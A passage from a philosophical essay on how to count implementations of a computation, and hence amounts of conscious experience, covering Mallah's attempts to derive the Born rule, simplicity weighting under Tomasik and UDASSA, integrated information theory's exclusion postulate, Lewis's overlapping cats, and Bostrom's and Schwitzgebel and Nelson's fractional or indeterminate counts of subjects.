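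Any noise that fills configuration space might also produce observers. By chance, it would sometimes form a working brain with no body or history, known as a *Boltzmann brain*. Such brains would be extremely rare, but configuration space is so large that they could still have more measure in total than ordinary brains. If they did, we should expect to be among them, and our orderly experience suggests that we are not.

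### Partial independence

Ten years later, Mallah had not found a better approach. *Independence Criteria for Implementations* concludes that increasing the amplitude doesn't seem to allow more implementations under either the substate-style criterion or full independence, so only competition with noise could make the Born rule appear to hold. The paper doesn't mention the equal-norm conjecture.

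The post ends with an unfinished third proposal, *partial independence*, which describes the kind of criterion he hopes to find. It would avoid the Problem of Size but let amplitude affect the count more directly. He says that extra complexity would be a drawback and that avoiding the problems with noise would be an advantage. He doesn't give a rule, so we can't apply partial independence even to the two-switch box.

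The contents page of Mallah's blog, *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics*, lists linear dynamics and noise, compatibility with the Born rule, Boltzmann brains, and possible changes to physics as further topics after this post. It also mentions a future paper on the application to quantum mechanics. None of these seems to have appeared.

### Choosing a criterion to fit

If Mallah ever completes partial independence, he will have designed it to reproduce the Born rule, so a critic could say that it explains nothing. Mallah makes much the same complaint about theories that add special laws linking physics to consciousness, because their proponents can choose laws that give any result.

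He has a partial defence. Intuitions about counting are uncertain, so it is reasonable to let observation choose between otherwise plausible criteria, as scientists often do when settling the details of a theory. The criterion must also give sensible answers for switches, balls and duplicated brains, which have nothing to do with quantum mechanics. If a rule devised only for those cases turned out to give squared amplitudes, that would be impressive evidence for the rule.

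None of Mallah's proposals does this, because each gets the square in the Born rule from an assumption that the classical cases don't support: pieces of equal length, an even grid, or uniform noise. At most, they show that computationalism and the Born rule are compatible. Mallah wrote in 2008 that it would be enough to find any method of counting that agreed with the rule and had no other implausible implications. But if we use the rule to choose the method, we can't also claim that the method predicts the rule.

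Recent work on counting branches gives the equal-norm conjecture some independent support. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, proposes dividing the wavefunction into branches of equal amplitude and comparing their numbers, which gives the Born rule. He rejects the old practice of counting one branch per result because any realistic measurement produces huge numbers of branches for each result. He argues that his method is not ad hoc, since Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas in a similar way, and Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac all used the same procedure for gases in equilibrium.

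Saunders also requires a count to change gradually when the wavefunction does. The substate-style criterion fails this requirement because the count can jump from one to two as soon as a component's amplitude rises above zero. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, he accepts that branches may have no definite total number but holds that the ratios can still be meaningful. Mallah's conjecture also makes only the ratios meaningful. But Saunders counts branches, not minds, so a computationalist would still need a reason to think that branches of equal amplitude contain equal numbers of implementations.

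Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, disputes Saunders's solution and defends a rule that conflicts with the Born rule. Suppose a physicist measures an electron's spin with her eyes closed, and a machine measures a second electron only if the first is up. When she opens her eyes, there are two branches in which the first electron was up and one in which it was down. Khawaja thinks she should give "up" a probability of 2/3, even if the amplitudes for the first electron were equal, in which case the Born rule gives 1/2. If she had looked before the second measurement, his rule would have given 1/2.

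Wallace objects to simpler kinds of branch counting because their probabilities change in this way as more branches appear. Mallah can't object to the change itself, since he thinks measure can rise and fall over time. But if every branch had the same measure, the second measurement would have increased the total measure from two to three, and countless other branchings would increase it further every second. Observers should then expect to live very late, a consequence Mallah rejected in 2007.

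## Can mappings be weighted, excluded or counted in fractions instead?

The Born rule gives some branches more weight than others, and we could weight mappings in a similar way. Under Mallah's criteria, a mapping either belongs to the independent set and adds one to the measure, or adds nothing. If each contrived mapping added only a tiny amount, we might be able to include them all without testing for independence.

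### Weights for simple mappings

Tomasik suggests something like this in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He wants to work out how good or bad a physical system's experiences are. Since the system has many interpretations, he takes a weighted average over all of them:

value of p = Σ w(i) V(cᵢ)

Here p is the system, cᵢ is the computation it performs under interpretation i, and V is the moral value of that computation. The weights w(i) add up to one for each system.

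Tomasik weights interpretations mainly by simplicity. An interpretation can be written as a program that takes a complete description of the system and prints the formal state at each step. If the shortest such program has K bits, the interpretation's weight is proportional to 2^-K, so every extra bit halves the weight. Almond similarly argued that if a short program can find an algorithm in a system, many other programs should find it too, but if only a very long program can find it, programs that do so should be rare.

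In the box whose switches have magnitudes 1 to n, each mapping's list of recognised magnitudes must include the starting magnitude s. An arbitrary list therefore takes n - 1 bits, one for each of the other magnitudes, to record whether it is included. This gives each list a weight of 2^-(n-1), and since there are 2^(n-1) lists, their weights add up to one.

Some lists have shorter descriptions. Suppose a description can begin with 0, meaning "recognise every magnitude", or with 1, followed by a full list. The table gives the weights for n = 3 and s = 2. They leave out the length of the description of the rest of the mapping, which is the same for all four.

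| Magnitudes on the list | One bit per optional magnitude | With the short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2, 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The total weight can't exceed one in any code where no description is the beginning of another. If we tossed a coin to produce the bits, each description of k bits would come up with probability 2^-k, and at most one could come up. So the 6.3 × 10^29 lists for n = 100 together weigh no more than one simple mapping, and the same is true of the 10^20 ways to choose one part from each of ten balls.

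Weighting mappings by simplicity therefore removes the exponential growth without any rule about independence. It also gives the natural mapping the most weight, at least in a code with the short instruction. Tomasik's other main factors, reliability and counterfactual robustness, favour the same mapping because it would still have worked if the box had started at a different magnitude.

Tomasik doesn't insist on counterfactual robustness. He imagines taking a conscious program that runs on one particular input, replacing its variables with the values they take on that input, and deleting every branch that doesn't run. He finds it strange that the shorter program should be less conscious when it does almost the same thing. The box whose motor always flips the second switch follows the two-switch rule from only two of its four starting states. Tomasik might therefore give it some weight, though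 Mallah gives it none.

False implementations also keep some weight. A clock and a four-position dial can imitate the two-switch computation if the mapping contains the computation's rule. Writing out the rule takes eight bits, two for the state that follows each of the four states. On this rough estimate, the clock and dial have 1/256 of the weight of a real box, however long they run. The reduction is much greater for a complicated mind, but enough clocks could make up for any fixed reduction.

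Tomasik points out a related difficulty, which is that simple computations would receive most of the weight. For example, if we call everything before noon state A and everything after noon state B, any object carries out the step from A to B, and the mapping is extremely short. He suggests that the moral value of such computations might be small enough to compensate, but he also considers accepting that they matter more than humans because there are so many of them.

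He also tries treating the weight as the probability that a computation "produced" the physical system, which Bayes' theorem makes proportional to

P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The first factor gives more weight to computations that predict the system in detail, and the second gives more weight to simpler ones. But scientists judge physical theories by the same criteria, so with enough data the laws of physics might get the most weight. The weighting would then pick out the motion of every particle in the box rather than the two digits.

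Another problem is that making the weights add up to one for each system moves the overcounting from the choice of mapping to the choice of system. The weights for two boxes in a crate add up to two if each box is a system, but to one if the crate is a single system. If we count each box and the crate, the total is three, as in Pruss's example of the duplicated mind. Tomasik allows any part of the universe to be a system, including a box without one of its screws.

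### Paying for the address

A proposal from the everything-list, where Mallah also developed his ideas, handles the choice of system by including the system's location in the description. Wei Dai first suggested it, and Hal Finney developed it. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) described the proposal, now called UDASSA, as a combination of the "universal distribution" and the "absolute self-selection assumption".

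*Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's fuller statement, explains both parts. The universal distribution gives every pattern of information the probability that a universal computer running a random program would print it. The self-selection assumption is that each of us should regard our present moment of experience as a random choice from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely.

In a 2008 message, "Re: MGA 1", Finney applies the theory to brains. He assumes that science will eventually describe each experience as an abstract pattern. Every program of length L that prints the pattern adds 2^-L to its measure. A fairly short program could simulate the universe from the Big Bang, locate a certain place and time, and translate the neural activity there into the pattern. Finney had estimated that this would take tens of thousands of bits, whereas the raw neural data would take billions.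 A program that used a rock would have to contain nearly the whole pattern itself, so it would add almost nothing to the pattern's measure.

A description that needs k bits to specify the mapping therefore has a factor of 2^-k, and the lists of magnitudes again add up to about one. But this time the description must also include the address. Suppose it takes 300 bits to locate either Pruss's mind A or its distant duplicate A*. The composite A** needs both addresses, so its description is about 300 bits longer and its contribution is smaller by a factor of about 10^90. The total is almost exactly two, as Pruss thinks it should be.

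Larger computers count for more under UDASSA because we can specify their location less precisely. If we double a computer's length, width and height, we save about one bit for each coordinate, and its measure rises by a factor of eight. If it runs at half the speed, we save another bit on the time. Finney tentatively accepted these consequences. Measure grows in proportion to volume, as Almond would like, and not exponentially. Tomasik disagrees with this part, since he writes in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that the type of wiring and the density of the material wouldn't matter.

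The growth with volume also depends on how the program finds the computer. If the program locates one corner of the machine and then follows the wires, a thicker machine would take no fewer bits to describe, so thickness might not matter. We would have to know the shortest programs to settle this, and there is no general method for finding them.

Giving more measure to whatever is easier to find also leads to strange advice. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, reports an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who accepted the theory might buy a unique arrow pointing at themselves, because being easier to find would increase their measure. Wei Dai replied that the money might be better spent elsewhere and that the arrow might not help much. Even if the arrow isn't worth buying, it seems wrong that it could give someone more experience.

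Finney's treatment of recordings differs even more from Mallah's. He thinks a detailed recording of a brain might contribute vastly more to an experience than the brain did, because the recording lasts longer and we can specify its time less precisely. Mallah excludes recordings because they don't make the right transitions in other circumstances, but Finney counts a recording if a simple program can infer the same logical relationships from it.

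Simplicity weighting has another limit when some channels are idle. Suppose eleven two-switch boxes stand in a row and only box 1 is running, starting from 10. A mapping can follow one box, or it can follow a group of boxes and record whether the number of up switches is odd or even. Suppose also that the instruction to use a group takes ten extra bits, so all the group mappings together get 1/1,024 of the weight and the single-box mappings share the rest. If we switch on the other ten boxes, also from 10, the measure of the run rises by a factor of about 10.9, close to the intuitive answer of 11.

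With 10,001 boxes, switching on the other 10,000 multiplies the measure by only about 1,700. Half of the groups give the right run when only box 1 is running, because they include box 1. Half also give it when every box is running, because they contain an odd number of boxes. The group mappings therefore add the same amount in both cases. When there are many idle boxes, this amount is much larger than the share of a single box, so the contrived mappings together can outweigh the natural one even though each has a tiny weight.

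The choice of universal computer matters too. *Summary of UDASSA* defends the universal distribution as a natural choice because changing the computer changes probabilities by at most a constant factor. That factor matters little for long-run predictions, where more data can overwhelm it. But one experience and two differ by only a factor of two, and a 100-bit difference in length between two programs changes their relative weight by a factor of about 10^30.

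By 2007 Wei Dai had given up the theory. His thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) discusses a bet on two outcomes. One would leave 91 copies of the bettor and the other would leave only one, and the winnings go to the bettor's family. Finney agreed that the bettor should be more confident of being in the larger group, but thought most people would ignore this when betting and do whatever was best for their families. He concluded that the example didn't refute the theory.

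Dai came to think of the weights as a measure of how much he cared about different universes. In his reply to Nelson, he says he considers himself to be living in all the universes that fit his observations, and he cares less about the complicated ones. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory's history, he abandoned UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented UDASSA in 2011.

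Dai and Tomasik both treat the weights as an expression of values. That makes the arbitrariness of the weights easier to accept, since people can reasonably care about different things, but it doesn't help Mallah, who needs measure to make predictions.

### Counting only the best candidate

We could instead keep whole numbers and count only the best of several overlapping candidates, as the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory does. The theory gives each physical system a number, Φ, for how much its parts affect each other as a whole, beyond what they would do if we cut the system into separate pieces. Under its *exclusion postulate*, a system is conscious only if no overlapping system has a higher Φ. A brain can then be conscious without the same brain minus one neuron, or a pair of people, also being conscious.

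This is an answer to the boundary problem of Fekete and colleagues, which concerns parts of conscious systems, groups of them, and combinations of a brain and an irrelevant object. They say we could respond by giving up on measuring consciousness, accepting all the extra minds, or adding constraints that distinguish a whole system from its parts.

They also consider a constraint that involves calculating the measure for every combination of a system's parts and looking for peaks, which they call "hotspots". For example, if the measure was consistently higher for the cortex and cerebellum together than for the cortex alone, that would be a reason to think the cerebellum contributes to consciousness. Two separate peaks in a split brain would suggest two minds. But they regard this method as ad hoc, and it is difficult to test because we can't observe another mind directly. Even a patient who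 was partly conscious during an operation can usually report it only afterwards.

They prefer to look for properties that belong to a system as a whole, regardless of what an observer decides to call a system. Their definition of implementation is also much stricter than Mallah's. Each element of the formal model must correspond to one physical element, and each state of the formal element to one state of the physical element. So a switch with seven positions can't implement a bit, which has only two states. Read literally, the definition eliminates all four mappings of the rebuilt box, including the natural one.

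This removes the slack that caused the Problem of Size, but it also makes the box perform a different computation whenever we add a magnitude that it never uses. We could avoid that by treating all the positive positions as one physical state, but we would then need a reason for grouping the positions by sign rather than by some shorter list, which raises the original question again.

The exclusion postulate doesn't apply directly to the two-switch box. The first switch affects the second but not vice versa, so the pair has no integrated information and doesn't count as a conscious whole. Φ also depends on the physical connections inside a machine, so two computers running the same program can have very different values of Φ. A computationalist could still apply the rule to mappings, for instance by scoring each mapping by how many of the box's positions it covers and keeping only the highest-scoring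 of any that overlap.

| Magnitudes on the list | Positions covered | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | No |
| 1, 2 | 8 | No |
| 2, 3 | 8 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | Yes |

Only the mapping that recognises every magnitude is counted, so the count is one. With two separate boxes, the best mappings don't overlap, so the count is two.

But there isn't always a single best mapping. If we take each digit from one part of a ball, every part does equally well. If a lamp copies a switch, the mapping that uses the lamp ties with the one that uses the switch. Counting all the tied mappings brings back the overcount, while counting none implies that there is no experience. We could count one without choosing which. This works if the tied mappings all give the same computation, but not for the three-level gate, which we can read as AND or as OR. If a brain had two equally good readings that gave different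 experiences, the rule wouldn't determine which experience existed.

Exclusion also makes whether someone is conscious depend on what surrounds them. Pruss imagined a miniature person doing the job of one component in a brain. If the brain had a higher Φ than the person inside it, that person would stop being conscious when they took over the job, even though nothing had changed inside their own head.

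### Almost one cat

The philosopher David Lewis considered the same kind of overcount for ordinary objects in *Many, but Almost One* (1993). Suppose a cat on a mat has 1,000 loose hairs. The whole animal seems to be a cat, but so does all of it except the first hair, all of it except the second, and so on. That makes 1,001 cats, although there is only one on the mat.

One of Lewis's solutions is that these candidates are almost identical, because they share nearly all their parts. We ordinarily count things that overlap this much as one, so we count one cat even though there are strictly many. Unlike the exclusion postulate, this solution doesn't require selecting one candidate over the others.

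Some of the extra mappings resemble the cats in that they overlap almost completely. If a machine has 100 balls, two mappings might use the same part of each of 99 balls and different parts of only one. But if we keep changing one ball at a time, each mapping is almost identical to the next, and after 100 steps we reach one that shares no matter with the first. So we can't count them all as one on the grounds that they are nearly identical, although the balls make only one calculation. Similarly, two lists of 100 magnitudes can share only the starting magnitude.

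Lewis's other solution is that we have never decided which candidate the word "cat" refers to. Whichever one we chose, we would exclude the rest, so there is one cat on every choice. Similarly, we could say that every acceptable way of choosing a mapping for the box gives one implementation. This avoids the problem of ties, but it makes the number depend on a decision about words. That seems fine for cats, since nothing about the animal depends on how we count it. But for a computationalist who thinks each implementation produces its own pain, the amount of pain can't depend on how we use the word "implementation".

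### Between one experience and two

All these approaches still have difficulty with partly separate systems. If full independence is required, two machines with billions of switches can count as one because a single pair of switches can't differ. Bostrom takes a more gradual approach in *Quantity of experience*, where he considers two ways of adding insulation in stages to divide a copper computer into two.

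In the first, we insulate one component after another. Initially, only single logic gates have separate halves, and the signals from both halves join again before the next gate. Bostrom thinks this doesn't duplicate any experience, because one gate is much too simple to produce any. As we extend the insulation, longer stretches of the circuit run in parallel before they rejoin. If a stretch is large enough and stays separate long enough to produce some experience by itself, that part of the experience now occurs twice.

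In Pruss's red and blue circuits, parts of a second stream of experience can therefore appear long before the last cut, as soon as large enough sections of the two circuits are separate. No single joint is then uniquely important, but we need to know how much circuitry an experience requires.

The second way is to put a very thin sheet of insulation through the whole computer and gradually make it thicker. Bostrom models the imperfect sheet as a set of devices that let signals cross with probability P. When P is 1, there is one computer, and when P is 0, there are two. If the devices are set only once, before the computation starts, this is like the first case, because some sections are insulated and others aren't.

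The difficult case is when the devices keep switching at random, P is fairly high, and by enormous coincidence no signal ever crosses. The halves behave as if separate, but they could easily have been connected. Bostrom suggests that duplication might be a matter of degree here, with the whole experience occurring more than once but less than twice, perhaps 1.78 times.

Bostrom supports the idea of fractional experience with the example of a single computer made from unreliable parts. Suppose an AND gate gives the right output with probability 0.99. A run that uses such gates 1,000 times has only about a 0.004 percent chance of having no errors, but occasionally one will succeed. If we make the gates less and less reliable, we eventually reach a machine whose outputs are random and which implements nothing, even if it happens to print the right sequence. Bostrom thinks it is implausible that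 the experience vanishes suddenly at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that the amount must fall gradually and that a machine might have 0.85 of an experience.

When the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, its quality stays the same, so it doesn't feel milder. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that one person having a certain pain is less pain than two people having it. This gives him a reply to Chalmers, who argued that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with chips would notice if their experience faded. If only the quantity falls, the person has nothing to notice.

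UDASSA also allows degrees, but the decline is steep. Finney discusses Alice, whose neurons no longer work properly but still fire in the right pattern because cosmic rays happen to hit them. If describing this luck takes 100 extra bits, her contribution falls by a factor of about 10^30, and Finney would consider her a zombie. Bostrom doesn't give a formula, so we can't say how quickly the amount of experience falls on his view.

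The boxes joined by gears show why the two kinds of partial duplication are different. Suppose the gears join only the first switches, so the first digits must agree but the second digits can differ. The pair has 8 possible joint states, compared with 16 for two separate boxes and 4 for two boxes with every switch joined. We could define the number of implementations as the number of two-digit states we would need to describe the pair:

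log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

Bostrom doesn't propose this formula, which obscures a distinction he makes. His first case suggests that the boxes have one copy of the first digit and two copies of the second, rather than one and a half copies of the whole computation. There would be a fractional number of copies of the whole computation if the gears joined both pairs of switches but slipped at random.

Counting in fractions still gives one for the switch with spare magnitudes. No two of the four mappings can disagree when both apply, so they aren't even partly separate. Bostrom's proposal is most useful once we have a test of independence and want a less abrupt answer from it.

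### When there is no definite number

A fraction may not always be the right answer either. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) use "subject" to mean a set of experiences that occur together, such as the taste of a cake and the warmth of tea. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, they distinguish an intermediate number of subjects, such as exactly 0.36, from an indeterminate number, where it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is one subject. They argue that at least one of these must be possible but don't choose between them.

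Their main argument uses an example from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which we join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until they form a single mind. If we set aside extreme views on which everything or nothing is conscious, the number of subjects either jumps at one connection or changes gradually. They find a jump implausible because such a small change would then make such a large difference. Their argument counts against full independence, where one gear can turn two experiences into one.

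It also counts against the exclusion postulate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, but only by drawing implausibly sharp lines. In another of their examples, an AI system in orbit is connected to 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. There may be 201 subjects if the connections are few, but only one if there are enough of them. If only the system with the highest Φ counts, a single extra connection could reduce the number from 201 to 1.

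One could object that we can't imagine being 7/8 of a subject, or having two experiences that are only partly together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because imagining both experiences at once means imagining them fully together rather than only partly together. They add that a creature with partly separate minds might be able to imagine it in a way that is just as divided.

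The number of subjects can also be unclear when the number of experiences isn't. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe two aliens whose brains share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a motor. This looks like two subjects. In the opposite case, the aliens share a million experiences and each has only one of its own, which looks like one slightly divided subject. Between the two cases, there may be no definite number of subjects. But we could still count 2,000,001 experiences in the first case and 1,000,002 in the second. Mallah's measure is an amount of experience, so he might not need to count subjects. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson also doubt that there is one right way to divide a stream of experience into separate items.

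If the amount of experience itself were indeterminate, Mallah's probabilities would be too. Suppose the AI system and its robots all observe a red light, and 201 separate people observe a blue one. If the first group has a measure of 201, an observer who doesn't know which group they belong to should assign red a probability of 50 percent. If it has a measure of 1, the probability is about 0.5 percent. A definite fractional measure between 1 and 201 would also give a definite probability, but an indeterminate measure would not.
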